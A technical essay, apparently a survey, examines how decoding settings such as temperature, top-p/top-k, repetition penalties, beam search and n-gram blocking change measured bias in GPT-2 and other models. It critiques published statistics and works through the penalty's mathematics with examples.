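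Dhamala and colleagues found no method that was best in general. With enough tuning, temperature, top-k and top-p all reached about the same combinations of quality, diversity and bias. A claim that top-p is less biased than top-k therefore applies only to the values of p and k being compared. For example, Das and Balke found that at a temperature of 0.9, GPT-2 was less toxic with k = 50 than with p = 0.6, but more toxic with k = 70 than with p = 0.6.

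### A study that found the opposite

Das and Balke tested temperatures from 0.2 to 0.9 on six models: the 774-million-parameter GPT-2, GPT-Neo with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, and three versions of GPT-3 (Babbage, Curie and Davinci). They varied temperature with top-p or top-k fixed, then varied top-p or top-k with temperature fixed. Their prompts were ten respect templates and ten occupation templates, each about a Black person or a White person. They generated 150 continuations per prompt at every setting.

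For each series, Das and Balke calculated a rank correlation between the setting and the share of texts flagged as toxic or negative. The correlation is +1 if the share rises at every step and −1 if it falls at every step. Most correlations with temperature were negative. Das and Balke concluded that a higher temperature reduces toxicity and negative sentiment, that a higher p does the same when the temperature is high, and that k and beam width have no consistent effect.

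There were exceptions. With p fixed at 0.3, a higher temperature made GPT-2's texts about Black people on the respect prompts more toxic (+0.83) and more negative (+0.80). With p fixed at 0.9, it made Curie's more toxic (+0.87). The paper attributes these exceptions to randomness in generation because they are rare.

The statistics behind the main conclusion are also weaker than they look. Temperature took only eight values, and a rank correlation over eight points has to be at least 0.74 in size before it passes the usual 5 percent test. Many of the correlations that the paper counts as significant are smaller than that. For the respect prompts about Black people, the tally is:

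| Score | Correlations with temperature | Negative, with a printed p-value below 0.05 | Negative and at least 0.74 in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 21 | 19 | 15 |
| Negative sentiment | 21 | 17 | 7 |

Several of the printed p-values are about a tenth of what they should be, as if a decimal point had been misplaced. The paper prints a p-value of 0.035 for a correlation of −0.38, where the standard formula gives 0.35. For −0.52 it prints 0.018 instead of 0.19. A correlation of −0.01, which is close to zero, has a printed p-value of 0.03. Two rows of sentiment results are also nearly identical in the tables for respect and occupation, which suggests a copying error. The fall in toxicity still holds after these corrections, but the fall in negative sentiment is much less certain.

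Other errors hide an effect instead. When Das and Balke fixed the temperature at 0.3 and raised p, GPT-2's toxicity on the same prompts rose almost without interruption (a correlation of +0.97), and its negative sentiment rose at every step (+1.0). The printed p-values are 0.30 and 0.06, so the paper counts both as no correlation and describes scores at low temperature as random. But if there were no correlation, the chance of eight points falling in perfect order, upward or downward, would be about one in 20,000.

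The same thing happened with other prompts. Across both groups and both kinds of template, negative sentiment rose with p in 11 of 12 cases for GPT-2 and the two GPT-Neo models. The GPT-3 models showed no clear pattern. Dhamala and colleagues found the same rise when they raised p, so the two papers agree on this point more than their conclusions suggest.

Das and Balke found that GPT-2 was more toxic with a beam width above 20 than with any top-k or top-p setting they tried. Sheng and colleagues had earlier ranked beam search as the least biased method, but they measured differences between groups rather than overall toxicity. Both results could hold, since beam search could easily produce text that is equally unpleasant about everyone. Das and Balke suggest that searching for the most probable text brings out the strongest associations from the training data. Their sentiment scores showed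 no similar jump, so the effect may be limited to words that a toxicity classifier picks up.

### How much of the conflict can be explained

The remaining disagreement is about temperature. Dhamala and colleagues report no group whose negative rate fell as temperature rose, whereas Das and Balke report mostly decreases.

Model size may explain part of the difference between the two papers' results, since one used the smallest GPT-2 and the other a model six times larger. It cannot explain all of it, because both papers also tested GPT-Neo 1.3B. For that model, all 20 of Das and Balke's correlations between temperature and negative sentiment are below zero, and about half are statistically significant. The prompts are not a good explanation either, since both papers used templates from the same 2019 source and both included Black and White people.

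The choice of score explains more. The clearest falls in Das and Balke are in toxicity, which Dhamala and colleagues did not measure. A text can be negative without being toxic, for example when it describes someone losing a job or dying alone, so a higher temperature could bring more misfortune into the text and less abuse. Both papers measure sentiment, but the evidence for GPT-2 itself is thin. Of GPT-2's 20 correlations with temperature in Das and Balke, five are clearly negative, one is clearly positive and the other 14 could be chance.

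Both papers scored sentiment with VADER, but they drew the line between negative and other texts in different places. Dhamala and colleagues counted a text as negative if its overall score was −0.25 or lower. VADER gets this score by adding up the ratings of the words in a text, which run from −4 to 4, and rescaling the sum x:

score = x / √(x² + 15)

A sum of −1 gives exactly −0.25, so one mildly negative word in an otherwise neutral sentence is enough to reach that score. Such a word is more likely to appear when the vocabulary is more varied.

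Das and Balke instead required a "negative polarity score" of at least 0.5. VADER reports the proportion of a text that is negative as well as an overall score. If they used that proportion, a 50-token text would need roughly ten clearly negative words to qualify, and it would reach ten most easily by repeating a negative phrase. Both trends would then be correct, because GPT-2 tends to repeat itself at low temperatures. Raising the temperature would lower Das and Balke's count by breaking up the repetition, but it would also scatter more single negative words through the text, which would raise Dhamala and colleagues' count.

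This is only a guess. The negative sentiment axis in Das and Balke's charts runs to 40 percent, which seems high for such a strict test, so they may have meant the overall score instead. Scoring one set of texts with both rules would settle the question.

Truncation could also contribute. Das and Balke always combined temperature with top-p or top-k, while Dhamala and colleagues describe temperature as a separate method. If a model's negative words about a group are mostly rare, top-k with k = 10 would remove them at any temperature, while a higher temperature without truncation would make them more frequent.

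Neither trend is strong evidence about gaps between groups. Das and Balke measured toxicity and negativity for each group but left comparisons between groups to future work. They note that texts about Black people scored worse overall than texts about White people, but not whether temperature widened or narrowed the difference. Dhamala and colleagues found that gaps usually narrow as rates rise. "Temperature reduces bias" could thus be true in their paper because higher rates come with smaller gaps, and in Das and Balke's because the level itself falls.

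Nobody can therefore correct for a mismatch in temperature after the fact. If a baseline ran at temperature 1 and a new method at 0.7, we can't tell from the published evidence whether the difference made the new method look better or worse.

### Is the effect peculiar to GPT-2?

GPT-2 is a small model with no safety training, so measured bias might vary less in newer models. Studies from 2026 suggest that this is true of only some of them.

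The largest effects appear in computer code. In *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code*, Rabbi, Ling and colleagues (2026) asked four models from 2023 and 2024 to write short functions that make decisions about people, such as whether someone would suit a job in journalism. They ran each function on pairs of people who differed only in one attribute, such as gender, religion or age, and counted the function as biased if the answers differed. They used 343 tasks, with five functions per task at each temperature.

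| Model | Temperature 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 60.6% | 60.3% | 64.4% | 67.7% | 69.1% |
| CodeLlama 70B | 28.5% | 46.0% | 56.4% | 62.6% | 65.2% |
| codechat-bison | 40.1% | 35.5% | 28.1% | 21.8% | 19.4% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 36.7% | 44.4% | 42.7% | 41.2% | 38.6% |

CodeLlama is the least biased of the four models at a temperature of 1 but the second most biased at 0.2, where codechat-bison is the least biased. Rabbi and colleagues describe bias as a structural property of a model's weights, "rather than a sampling artifact". The biased code must come from the weights, but a score that more than doubles with temperature is a poor measure of the weights alone.

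The directions make sense if low temperature favours a model's most likely output. CodeLlama's most likely function may check a person's marital status or religion, while codechat-bison's may leave these out. But at least two rows of the detailed results contain a mistake. The overall figure counts functions biased on any attribute, so it can't be lower than the figure for a single attribute. It is lower than the 27.0 percent for age in codechat-bison's row at temperature 0.4, and lower than the 44.6 percent for employment status in Claude 3 Haiku's row at 0.6.

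Temperature mattered much less in a study of Nepali stereotypes. Pandey and Chhetri (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 4 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, on English sentences about gender, ethnicity, caste and religion in Nepal. They measured bias in two ways on a sample of 405 sentence pairs. When the models rated their agreement with each sentence, the share of pairs in which the stereotyped sentence got the higher rating rose from 0.36 at a temperature of 0 to 0.43 at 1. When the models completed the first six tokens of a stereotyped sentence, the share of stereotyped completions stayed between 0.740 and 0.755. Changing p also had little effect on the completions.

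Pandey and Chhetri see a curve in the completion figures that peaks at 0.3. If all seven models completed all 405 prompts, chance alone could produce differences of about two percentage points, so a flat line fits the figures just as well.

A flat line is weaker evidence of stability than it seems, because the completion score may not detect change. The score compares the words of each completion with those of the original stereotyped sentence and of a counter-stereotype. The prompt comes from the stereotyped sentence, which favors that sentence. The stated rule also requires a similarity above 0.7, but the average similarity was about 0.22. That is too low for the reported three-quarters of completions to have passed, so either the rule or the reported rate must be wrong.

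Temperature and text length also had little effect on measured bias in GPT-3. Akyürek and colleagues tested four combinations of the two on BOLD and found a female-to-male toxicity ratio of 0.83 to 0.85 with one classifier and 1.60 to 1.83 with another. Changing the classifier therefore reversed which gender had the higher toxicity score, while changing the decoding settings did not.

Some researchers now avoid sampling altogether. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire with 62 statements and four possible answers to each. They read the probability the model assigned to each option and calculated the average position these probabilities imply, which removes the noise of random draws. The results still changed with the wording of the instructions, the language and the answer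 format. They also shifted systematically when the models wrote a response in their own words before choosing an option.

Reading probabilities doesn't fully remove the effect of temperature either, because the probabilities assume a temperature of 1. Suppose a model gives "agree" a probability of 0.55 and "disagree" 0.45, and the answers count as +1 and −1. The average position is 0.10, but it would be 0.20 at a temperature of 0.5 and 1 under greedy decoding. A user who talks to the model at a low temperature would therefore find it more opinionated than the 0.10 average suggests.

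Earlier text can also change a model's choices, which helps explain why length matters. In *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026) asked five open models to fill in "he" or "she" for a person whose gender the sentence leaves open, such as a mechanic who phones a customer. Without further context, the choices of four models correlated with gender stereotypes about the role. The researchers then added a sentence before this one, with a pronoun for the customer. That pronoun gives no information about the mechanic, but it shifted the models' choices, and most of the correlations with stereotypes disappeared.

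Kumar and colleagues varied the context, not the decoding settings. But in open-ended generation the model produces its own context. If a higher temperature makes it mention a second person early on, the pronoun for that person may influence every later pronoun, and a bias score taken after 50 tokens will include any such effect.

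## How a repetition penalty works, and why it is extreme on GPT-2

A repetition penalty lowers the logit of every token that has already appeared in the text, whereas temperature, top-k and top-p apply the same rule whatever words the text contains. Researchers add the penalty because GPT-2 tends to get stuck repeating itself. But on the smallest GPT-2, an ordinary setting can make a repeated word billions of times less likely. The affected words include the pronouns and group names that many bias scores depend on.

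### Why GPT-2 falls into loops

Greedy decoding often ends in a loop. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained a model of 750 million parameters, about the size of the second-largest GPT-2, on Wikipedia articles. When they gave it a passage about a lunar crater, it added one new sentence and then wrote "The South Crater is located on the southern edge of the northern highlands" over and over. In the human-written Wikipedia text, only about 0.02 percent of sentences repeated the one before.

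To find the cause, Xu and colleagues fed the model the same sentence up to 100 times in a row and tracked the probability of each token. After one copy, more than 90 percent of the tokens were more likely than they had been the first time. For example, "oranges" is more likely after "I love oranges. I love" than after "I love" alone. The probabilities kept rising with each copy until they levelled off, and this happened even with strings of random words.

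The effect was strongest for sentences that were already probable before they were repeated, and greedy decoding tends to produce such sentences. Once a sentence has been repeated a few times, its next word is so probable that no other word can replace it as the most likely choice.

Zhu, Hao and Wang (2023), in *Penalty Decoding*, found the same feedback in the largest GPT-2. They measured the share of four-token sequences in its output that were repeats with a higher average probability than before. It was 38 percent with greedy decoding, 5 percent with top-k at k = 5 and 2 percent with top-p at 0.95. Sampling helps because drawing an unlikely token can break a loop before repetition makes it more probable.

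Mahaut and Franzon (2025) argue in *Repetitions are not all alike* that several distinct mechanisms can sustain repetition, so feedback may not be the only cause. Ginart, Kodali and colleagues (2025) report in *Lempel-Ziv Penalty* that recent chat models largely do without a penalty, but that open reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1 still loop at low temperatures.

### The original penalty and its flaw

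The repetition penalty comes from the paper that introduced CTRL, one of the models in BOLD's comparison. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, wanted to decode greedily without getting loops. If the prompt asks for the capital of Australia, a well-trained model gives Canberra the highest probability, but sampling will sometimes return Melbourne or Sydney. Greedy decoding gets the answer right and then tends to repeat itself. Their solution was to keep nearly greedy decoding and divide the logit of every token the model had already generated by a factor θ:

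z′ᵢ = zᵢ/θ if token i has already appeared, and zᵢ otherwise

They found that θ ≈ 1.2 gave a good balance between truthful text and little repetition.

Dividing a logit lowers it only if it is positive. Dividing 12 by 1.2 lowers it to 10, but dividing −12 by 1.2 raises it to −10. A repeated token with a negative logit therefore becomes more likely. This rarely mattered for CTRL, whose logits are mostly positive. But Hugging Face's software applied the same rule to other models, and in December 2019 Patrick von Platen pointed out in *fix repetition penalty error in modeling_utils.py* that GPT-2's logits tend to be negative. Until then, setting θ = 1.2 on GPT-2 with this software usually encouraged repetition.

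Von Platen's correction, which Hugging Face accepted on 25 December 2019, treats the two signs differently. For a token that has already appeared,

z′ᵢ = zᵢ/θ if zᵢ ≥ 0
z′ᵢ = θzᵢ if zᵢ < 0

wassname (2026) posted a copy of the code as *hf transformers repetition penalty*, and it has the same rule. The rule is easy to misread. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the correct formula but wrongly adds that both cases push the logit toward zero. Multiplying −12 by 1.2 gives −14.4, which is further from zero. Moving a negative logit toward zero would make the token more likely.

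The software applies the penalty at most once per token, according to Hugging Face's *Utilities for Generation*, so a token that has appeared fifty times gets the same penalty as one that has appeared once.

### The same θ is far stronger on GPT-2

The correction fixed the direction of the penalty. Its strength still depends on how far the logit is from zero. The penalty lowers a repeated token's logit by

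(1 − 1/θ) × z if z is positive, and (θ − 1) × |z| if z is negative

The penalty lowers the logit of a token that has already appeared, which divides its odds against a token that has not appeared by the exponential of the drop. At θ = 1.2, a logit of 12 drops by 2, so the odds fall by a factor of about 7. A logit of −120 drops by 24, so the odds fall by a factor of about 26 billion.

Von Platen compared several models by generating five texts of up to 100 tokens with each. The table gives the average factor by which the penalty reduced a repeated token's probability:

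| Model | θ = 1.1 | θ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, smallest | 1 billion | 7 × 10²⁰ |
| DistilGPT-2 (a compressed GPT-2) | 23,000 | 2 billion |
| XLNet | 5 | 34 |
| CTRL | 4 | 31 |
| XLM | 2 | 3 |
| GPT (the 2018 predecessor of GPT-2) | 1 | 2 |

Averages of this kind overstate the typical case because a few enormous values dominate them. A 7 × 10²⁰-fold reduction corresponds to a logit of about −240. Even so, the difference between the models is too large to ignore. Rerunning GPT-2 at CTRL's θ of 1.2 would not fix BOLD's comparison of the two models, because 1.2 is a moderate penalty on CTRL and close to a ban on GPT-2.

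Hollows (2026), in *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties*, recorded the highest logit at each position during generation. The median of these values was −161 for the smallest GPT-2 and +13 for the 774-million-parameter version.

Suppose the top token at such a position has already appeared and its closest rival has not. The rival wins under greedy decoding if the penalty exceeds its distance from the top. The next table converts that distance into a ratio of probabilities. It shows how many times less likely than the top token a new word can be and still draw level with it:

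| θ | Smallest GPT-2 (logit −161) | 774-million GPT-2 (logit +13) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.02 | 25 | 1.3 |
| 1.1 | 10 million | 3.4 |
| 1.2 | 100 trillion | 9 |
| 1.3 | 10²¹ | 22 |

At these medians, θ = 1.02 on the smallest GPT-2 is a slightly stronger penalty than θ = 1.3 on another model from the same family. A study that runs both models at θ = 1.2 therefore penalizes repetition much more strongly on the smallest one, though its methods section would report the same value for both.

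The penalty's strength also varies within a single text. In the smallest GPT-2, the highest logit ranged from about −230 to +150 over the middle 80 percent of positions, and 17 percent of the logits of repeated tokens were positive. The penalty has almost no effect where the logits are near zero, but it makes repeating any earlier token nearly impossible where they are far below zero.

Researchers still use high values of θ. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) set it to 1.45 to suppress the loops that can result from steering, or altering a model's internal activity to change its output. *LoRA for Gender-Inclusive Rewriting and Activation Steering for Counter-Narrative Generation* (2026) also combined steering with a penalty, and reports loops mainly when the steering was too strong. Readers would need the model's logits to tell how severe a penalty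 of 1.45 was.

### A harmless offset that changes the pronoun

A model's logits have no natural zero. If a constant c is added to all of them, the softmax gives the same probabilities as before, because the factor exp(c) cancels:

exp(zᵢ + c) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ + c) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Such a constant is a logit offset. Training adjusts a model only through its probabilities, so it does not push the offset toward any particular value. The offset does not affect the results of greedy decoding, temperature, top-k or top-p, but it does change the effect of the repetition penalty, because the penalty divides positive logits and multiplies negative ones.

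Suppose GPT-2 is continuing a text that contains "she" but not "he", and the next-token logits are −100 for "she" and −102 for "he". The difference of 2 makes "she" e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as "he".

With θ = 1.02, the logit of "she" falls to −102, equal to that of "he". With θ = 1.2, it falls to −120, which is 18 below "he" and makes "he" about 66 million times as likely.

Adding 110 to every logit before applying the penalty gives "she" a logit of 10 and "he" a logit of 8, so the odds are still 7.4 to 1 in favor of "she". With θ = 1.2, the penalty lowers the logit of "she" to 10/1.2 ≈ 8.33. This is still a third of a unit above the logit of "he", which makes the odds 1.4 to 1.

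| θ | Original logits (−100 and −102) | After adding 110 (10 and 8) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "she", 7.4 to 1 | "she", 7.4 to 1 |
| 1.02 | even | "she", 6.1 to 1 |
| 1.1 | "he", 3,000 to 1 | "she", 3.0 to 1 |
| 1.2 | "he", 66 million to 1 | "she", 1.4 to 1 |
| 1.3 | "he", 1.4 trillion to 1 | "he", 1.4 to 1 |

Without a penalty, no test of the output could distinguish the two versions of the model. At θ = 1.2, greedy decoding produces "he" with one version and "she" with the other.

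### How much text an offset changes

Hollows tested this on real models by having each one greedily continue 200 openings from Wikipedia articles, each 32 tokens long, for 200 tokens. Hollows did this twice per model, once with 5 added to every logit and once with 5 subtracted, and compared the two runs at all 40,000 positions.

With θ = 1, the runs were identical, as follows from the algebra. With θ = 1.3, 58 percent of the tokens differed on the smallest GPT-2 and 96 percent on the 774-million-parameter version. For the other three models, Pythia 2.8B and two versions of Qwen2.5 7B, the figure was between 92 and 94 percent. Hollows got the same 96 percent for the larger GPT-2 with vLLM and llama.cpp, two other widely used programs.

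These percentages mostly reflect how early the two continuations diverged. They do not mean that the offset changes 58 or 96 percent of individual decisions, because one different token changes the context for all the later ones. After the first difference, the two continuations had almost nothing in common. On every model except the smallest GPT-2, the median text diverged by the tenth token. On the smallest GPT-2, it diverged at the 62nd, and 20 of the 200 texts never diverged.

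That later split does not make the penalty gentler on the smallest GPT-2. Shifting the logits by 5 in either direction makes little difference when they are in the hundreds and the penalty is already close to a ban. When Hollows shifted them by 161, the model's median, 71 percent of the tokens changed. In a smaller test with 16 openings, the original shift of 5 in either direction also changed 71 percent of the tokens at θ = 1.02, which looks like almost no penalty.

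Hollows then measured how unlikely the penalty had made the text by scoring it with the model's unpenalised probabilities. Each nat of reduction in log-probability divides the probability of the whole text by about 2.7. On the 774-million-parameter GPT-2, θ = 1.3 lowered the log-probability by 235 nats over 200 tokens with the released logits, but by only 57 after Hollows had shifted them by their median. The reduction was about four times as large with the released logits, even though the two versions of the model behave identically without the penalty.

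An earlier bug report for llama.cpp, *Suggested Fixes for mathematical inaccuracy in llama_sample_repetition_penalty function* (tysam-code, 2023), noted that the rule changes abruptly at a logit of zero, although adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax output. The project closed the report without changing the code.

### Beam search applies a different penalty

In Hugging Face's software, the same repetition penalty setting has a different effect under beam search than under greedy decoding or sampling. Beam search converts the logits to log-probabilities before applying the penalty, while the other two methods apply it to the raw logits. Hollows traced beam search's order of operations back to at least version 4.0.0, from 2020.

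Converting logits to log-probabilities removes any constant offset. Log-probabilities are never positive, so the program always multiplies a repeated token's log-probability by θ. Since θ log p = log p^θ, this changes the token's probability from p to p^θ before rescaling.

If "she" and "he" were the only two options in the example above, their probabilities would be 0.881 and 0.119, a ratio of 7.4 to 1 in favour of "she". A penalty of θ = 1.2 lowers the figure for "she" to 0.881^1.2 ≈ 0.859, which reduces the ratio to 7.2 to 1. At the same θ, greedy decoding with the original logits favoured "he" by 66 million to 1.

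The beam-search version barely affects a token whose probability is near 1, because the logarithm of that probability is near zero. It has more effect on unlikely tokens. At θ = 1.2, it reduces a probability of 0.001 to about 0.00025. Loops consist of tokens with very high probability, so this version only weakly discourages them.

Hollows looked for pairs of settings at which the two versions reduce repetition equally. On the smallest GPT-2, the log-probability version needed θ = 2.86 to match the ordinary version at 1.02, and no value up to 10 matched the ordinary version at 1.05. A researcher who compares greedy decoding with beam search at θ = 1.2 is therefore also comparing the two versions of the penalty.

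### Penalties that subtract

A simpler kind of penalty subtracts from the logit instead of rescaling it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives the form used by OpenAI's programming interfaces:

z′ᵢ = zᵢ − α × (number of times token i has appeared) − β if token i has appeared, and zᵢ otherwise

The α term is a frequency penalty, which grows each time the token repeats, and the β term is a presence penalty, which stays the same however often the token has appeared.

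Neither depends on the offset. A presence penalty of 1 lowers "she" from −100 to −101 in the first version of the example and from 10 to 9 in the second, and in both "she" is then 2.7 times as likely as "he". In Hollows's test, a presence penalty of 1 gave identical text under both offsets at all 40,000 positions on every model.

A presence penalty of 1 divides the odds of a repeated token against a new one by about 2.7 on every model. The amount of repetition can still differ, since a model with stronger loops needs a larger penalty to break them. The effect also depends on whether the penalty is subtracted before or after the logits are divided by the temperature. The formula in *RAID* (2024), a benchmark for detectors of machine-written text, subtracts it after. If a program subtracts it before, a temperature of 0.5 doubles the penalty.

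Subtractive penalties can also fail. Ginart and colleagues show a reasoning model, run at temperature 0 with a frequency penalty of 0.3, that repeated one token until the accumulated penalty grew too large, then switched to another and repeated that. They also found that a high multiplicative penalty can leave a model unable to use spaces and full stops.

Hugging Face came close to adopting a subtractive penalty. Von Platen leaned towards it after measuring the reductions in the first table, and another contributor to the discussion agreed. But Hugging Face kept the multiplicative rule, and Hollows notes that it is still the only repetition penalty built into the standard generation function, which many researchers use to run GPT-2.

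### The penalty also covers the prompt

Keskar and colleagues defined the repetition penalty for tokens the model has generated. Hugging Face's version also applies it to tokens in the prompt, a difference one user asked about in the forum post *In paper, repetition_penalty calculated only using generated tokens*.

In an example from Hugging Face's documentation, DistilGPT-2 without a penalty continues "I'm not going to" with "be able to do that" and begins the next sentence with "I'm going to". At θ = 1.1, the second sentence begins with "I'll just have to" instead. When the penalty is not applied to the prompt, the second sentence begins with "I'm going to" again.

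In April 2025, alex-jw-brooks (2025) added the option to skip the prompt for a speech model. That model worked well with a very high penalty on new tokens, but got much worse when the penalty also applied to the prompt. Hugging Face kept the old behaviour as the default to avoid changing existing results. There is no ordinary setting for excluding the prompt, so a researcher has to build the penalty separately and pass it to the generation function.

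Most bias tests name a group in the prompt, so the default affects them directly. After "The woman worked as", the penalty applies to "woman" but not "man" from the first generated token, and after "The man worked as" it applies to "man" but not "woman". Likewise, "Black", "gay" and "Christian" become less likely only in the texts about those groups. If the prompt contains "she" or "her", the penalty also applies to that pronoun from the start.

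### Likely effects on bias scores

No published study appears to have measured a gap between groups in GPT-2's text at several values of θ, so the effects on bias scores described here are inferences from how the penalty works.

The closest direct test is in *Code Red!* (2025), which reports an automated search for the temperature, top-p, top-k and repetition penalty that would make ten models' answers to programming requests most harmful. After ten steps per model, harmfulness had hardly changed, and temperature mattered more than the other settings. But ten steps can test only a few combinations of four settings. Whether a model complies with a request also probably depends on the first few words of its answer, when a repetition penalty has little generated text to act on. The result is therefore weak evidence about pronouns or descriptions of people in longer GPT-2 texts.

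Pronoun counts should show the clearest effect. In the example with the original logits, suppose GPT-2 has to write two pronouns, and neither "she" nor "he" has appeared yet. Without a penalty, both would be "she" in about 78 percent of texts. At θ = 1.2, the second pronoun is almost certain to differ from the first. A word counter would find one female and one male word in nearly every text, and the results would show perfect gender balance, although the model's unpenalised odds still favour "she" by more than 7 to 1.

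After that, the penalty covers both pronouns, and their logits are −120 and −122.4. A surname with a logit of −110 would rank above both, though it was originally about 22,000 times less likely than "she". GPT-2 would probably switch to names and other nouns, or start writing about someone else. The penalty applies to tokens, and GPT-2 has separate tokens for "She" and "she", so each form can still appear once without a penalty.

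The penalty applies to necessary repetition, such as pronouns in coherent writing, as much as to loops. Hollows measured the effect on JSON, a data format that must repeat the same brackets and quotation marks and is easy to check for correctness. On a model built for code, θ = 1.3 cut the share of valid JSON from 97 to 23 percent, while at θ = 1.1 it was still 95.5 percent. That model's logits are mostly positive, unlike GPT-2's, so GPT-2 could suffer similar damage at lower values of θ.

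The repetition penalty should have little direct effect on a measure that counts only the first pronoun after a prompt such as "The nurse said that". At a given position, the penalty does not change the relative odds of two words if neither has appeared yet. It could still change the words between the prompt and the pronoun, and those words could change the relative odds of the pronouns.

**Regard** scores could change because the text may no longer be clearly about the person in the prompt. If "he" replaces the second "she", a hostile sentence about him may count against the woman, or a hostile sentence about her may seem to be about someone else. Some classifiers also react to the group's name itself, so a penalty that keeps "gay" from appearing again could improve the scores of texts about gay people without making the descriptions any kinder.

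The repetition penalty could raise or lower toxicity scores. If GPT-2 falls into a loop of insults, the penalty breaks the loop. This should lower a score based on the proportion of hostile words, but not one that flags a text for a single insult. If GPT-2 would otherwise have repeated a harmless sentence, the penalty pushes it to write new words, which gives it more chances to write something hostile.

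The penalty also makes GPT-2's text more varied. Zhu and colleagues scored the diversity of the largest GPT-2's text from 0 to 100. Greedy decoding scored 20, and nearly greedy decoding with a repetition penalty scored 99, higher than any sampling method they tried. Only 55 percent of the tokens in the penalised text were the ones the model ranked most probable. Dhamala and colleagues found that more varied text was more negative and differed less between groups. If variety from a penalty has the same effect, raising θ would produce more negative text and smaller gaps between groups. But their varied text came from random sampling, while a penalty under greedy decoding forces the model away from particular words, so its effect may differ.

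A repetition penalty can also change text length. Zhu and colleagues warn that a high penalty can make the model generate the end-of-text token too early. In their experiment, the average length fell from 94 tokens with greedy decoding to 86 with the penalty. *SweCTRL-Mini* (2023), which describes a Swedish model patterned on CTRL, reports that a larger penalty made text lengths more variable, up to a point. Since the toxicity ratio between women and men on BOLD depends on text length, a penalty could change that ratio just by ending some texts sooner.

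## How n-gram blocking changes what can be said about each group

N-gram blocking stops GPT-2 from writing any sequence of n tokens twice. Unlike a repetition penalty, which makes a repeated word less likely wherever it comes up, blocking prohibits a word only when it would complete a repeated sequence. Text about people often repeats names and phrases such as "She was" and "worked as a", and blocking does not affect every group's text equally.

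### The rule

Before GPT-2 picks each token, the program does the following:

1. It takes the last n − 1 tokens of the text.
2. It finds every earlier place where the same tokens appear in the same order.
3. It collects the token that came next in each of those places.
4. It sets the logits of the collected tokens to minus infinity, which makes their probability zero.

The softmax then divides every other token's probability by 1 − b, where b is the total probability the forbidden tokens had before blocking. Top-k and top-p sampling rescale the remaining tokens in much the same way.

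A block therefore has the largest effect where the model is most certain of the next word. The 774-million-parameter GPT-2 gave "Trump" a probability of 0.96 after "Donald". If that probability were the same at a second mention, a block with n = 2 would force GPT-2 to choose a different word after "Donald", and each of the other words would become 25 times as likely.

With n = 1, no token can appear twice, as with an infinitely strong repetition penalty. Larger values of n allow repeats shorter than n tokens but still prevent longer ones, because every longer repeat contains a repeat of length n. *Resurrecting Submodularity for Neural Text Generation* (2019) reports that a block with n = 3 removed every repeated three-word sequence from a model's summaries, while single words and pairs still recurred.

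Unlike the repetition penalty, n-gram blocking does not depend on the logit offset, because it sets the logits of blocked tokens to minus infinity, and adding a constant does not change that. Setting n = 3 therefore applies the same rule to all four sizes of GPT-2, though it will block tokens more often in a model that repeats itself more.

### From news summaries to GPT-2

The rule became popular in summarisation. Paulus and colleagues (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, noticed that human-written summaries in two news datasets almost never contain the same three-word sequence twice, so during beam search they gave zero probability to any word that would complete a repeated sequence. That is a good reason to block repeats in a short news summary, but a weaker one in a long passage about one person, where some phrases ought to recur.

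*Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (2018) used a softer rule that banned repeated n-grams only within each sentence. Across sentences, it preferred combinations with fewer repeats, which improved quality slightly further.

The translation toolkit OpenNMT has its own version of n-gram blocking. According to its *Source code for onmt.translate.decode_strategy*, the program used to discard a whole candidate text if it contained a repeat, so a translation failed when every candidate had one. It now removes only the offending token. Users can also list tokens that exempt a sequence from the ban. The recipe in OpenNMT's *Summarization CNN/DM* sets n = 3 with a beam width of 10 and exempts any sequence containing a full stop or a sentence-boundary marker.

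N-gram blocking can visibly change published results. In *Add trigram block*, johngiorgi describes a long attempt to reproduce the scores of the summariser PRIMERA on a news dataset. Blocking repeated trigrams (n = 3) gave the closest match.

Hugging Face's *Source code for transformers.generation_utils* contains a version of n-gram blocking copied from fairseq, Facebook's toolkit for translation and similar tasks. This version is off by default and has no list of exempt tokens.

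N-gram blocking also works differently in GPT-2 than in a summariser. A typical summariser reads the article in one part of the network and writes the summary as a separate sequence in another, so the block covers only the summary. GPT-2 has a single sequence that begins with the prompt, and the code searches all of it. Hugging Face confirms in its current documentation that blocking includes the prompt for models of this type.

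The documentation's own example depends on the block covering the prompt as well as new tokens. Given "Today I", DistilGPT-2 without a block writes "I'm not sure if I'm going to be able to do it", where the first "I" comes from the prompt. With n = 2, the block forbids one token, the "'m" in the second "I'm", and this changes what the sentence is about. It now ends "I can get a better understanding of the nature of this issue". If the block had covered only new tokens, the second "I'm" would have been possible.

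Hugging Face offers a separate setting that forbids only the sequences found in the prompt. A bias researcher is more likely to want a block that ignores the prompt, but would have to write it, because the ordinary block's only parameter is n.

### A second job for the woman

Suppose the prompt is "The woman worked as a". The table shows what the prompt alone rules out for the rest of the text.

| n | What GPT-2 cannot write again | What it can still write |
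|---|---|---|
| 1 | "woman", "worked", "as", "a" | "she became mayor" |
| 2 | "woman worked", "worked as", "as a" | "she worked for a bank" |
| 3 | "woman worked as", "worked as a" | "she worked as an accountant" |
| 4 | "woman worked as a" | "she worked as a nurse" |

(The table leaves out sequences that start with the opening "The". GPT-2's tokens include the space before a word, so a "The" later in the line is a different token.)

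Blocking at n = 3 does not affect the first job. The prompt's last two tokens are "as a", and that pair has not appeared earlier, so step 2 finds no match. A test that records only the first job after the prompt should give much the same result with or without the block.

If GPT-2 writes "worked as" again, the block gives "a" a probability of zero because "worked as a" is already in the prompt. GPT-2 can then write that she later worked as an accountant but not that she worked as a nurse. If the probabilities without the block were 0.80 for "a", 0.10 for "an" and 0.10 for everything else, the block would raise the probability of "an" to 0.10/0.20, or 0.50.

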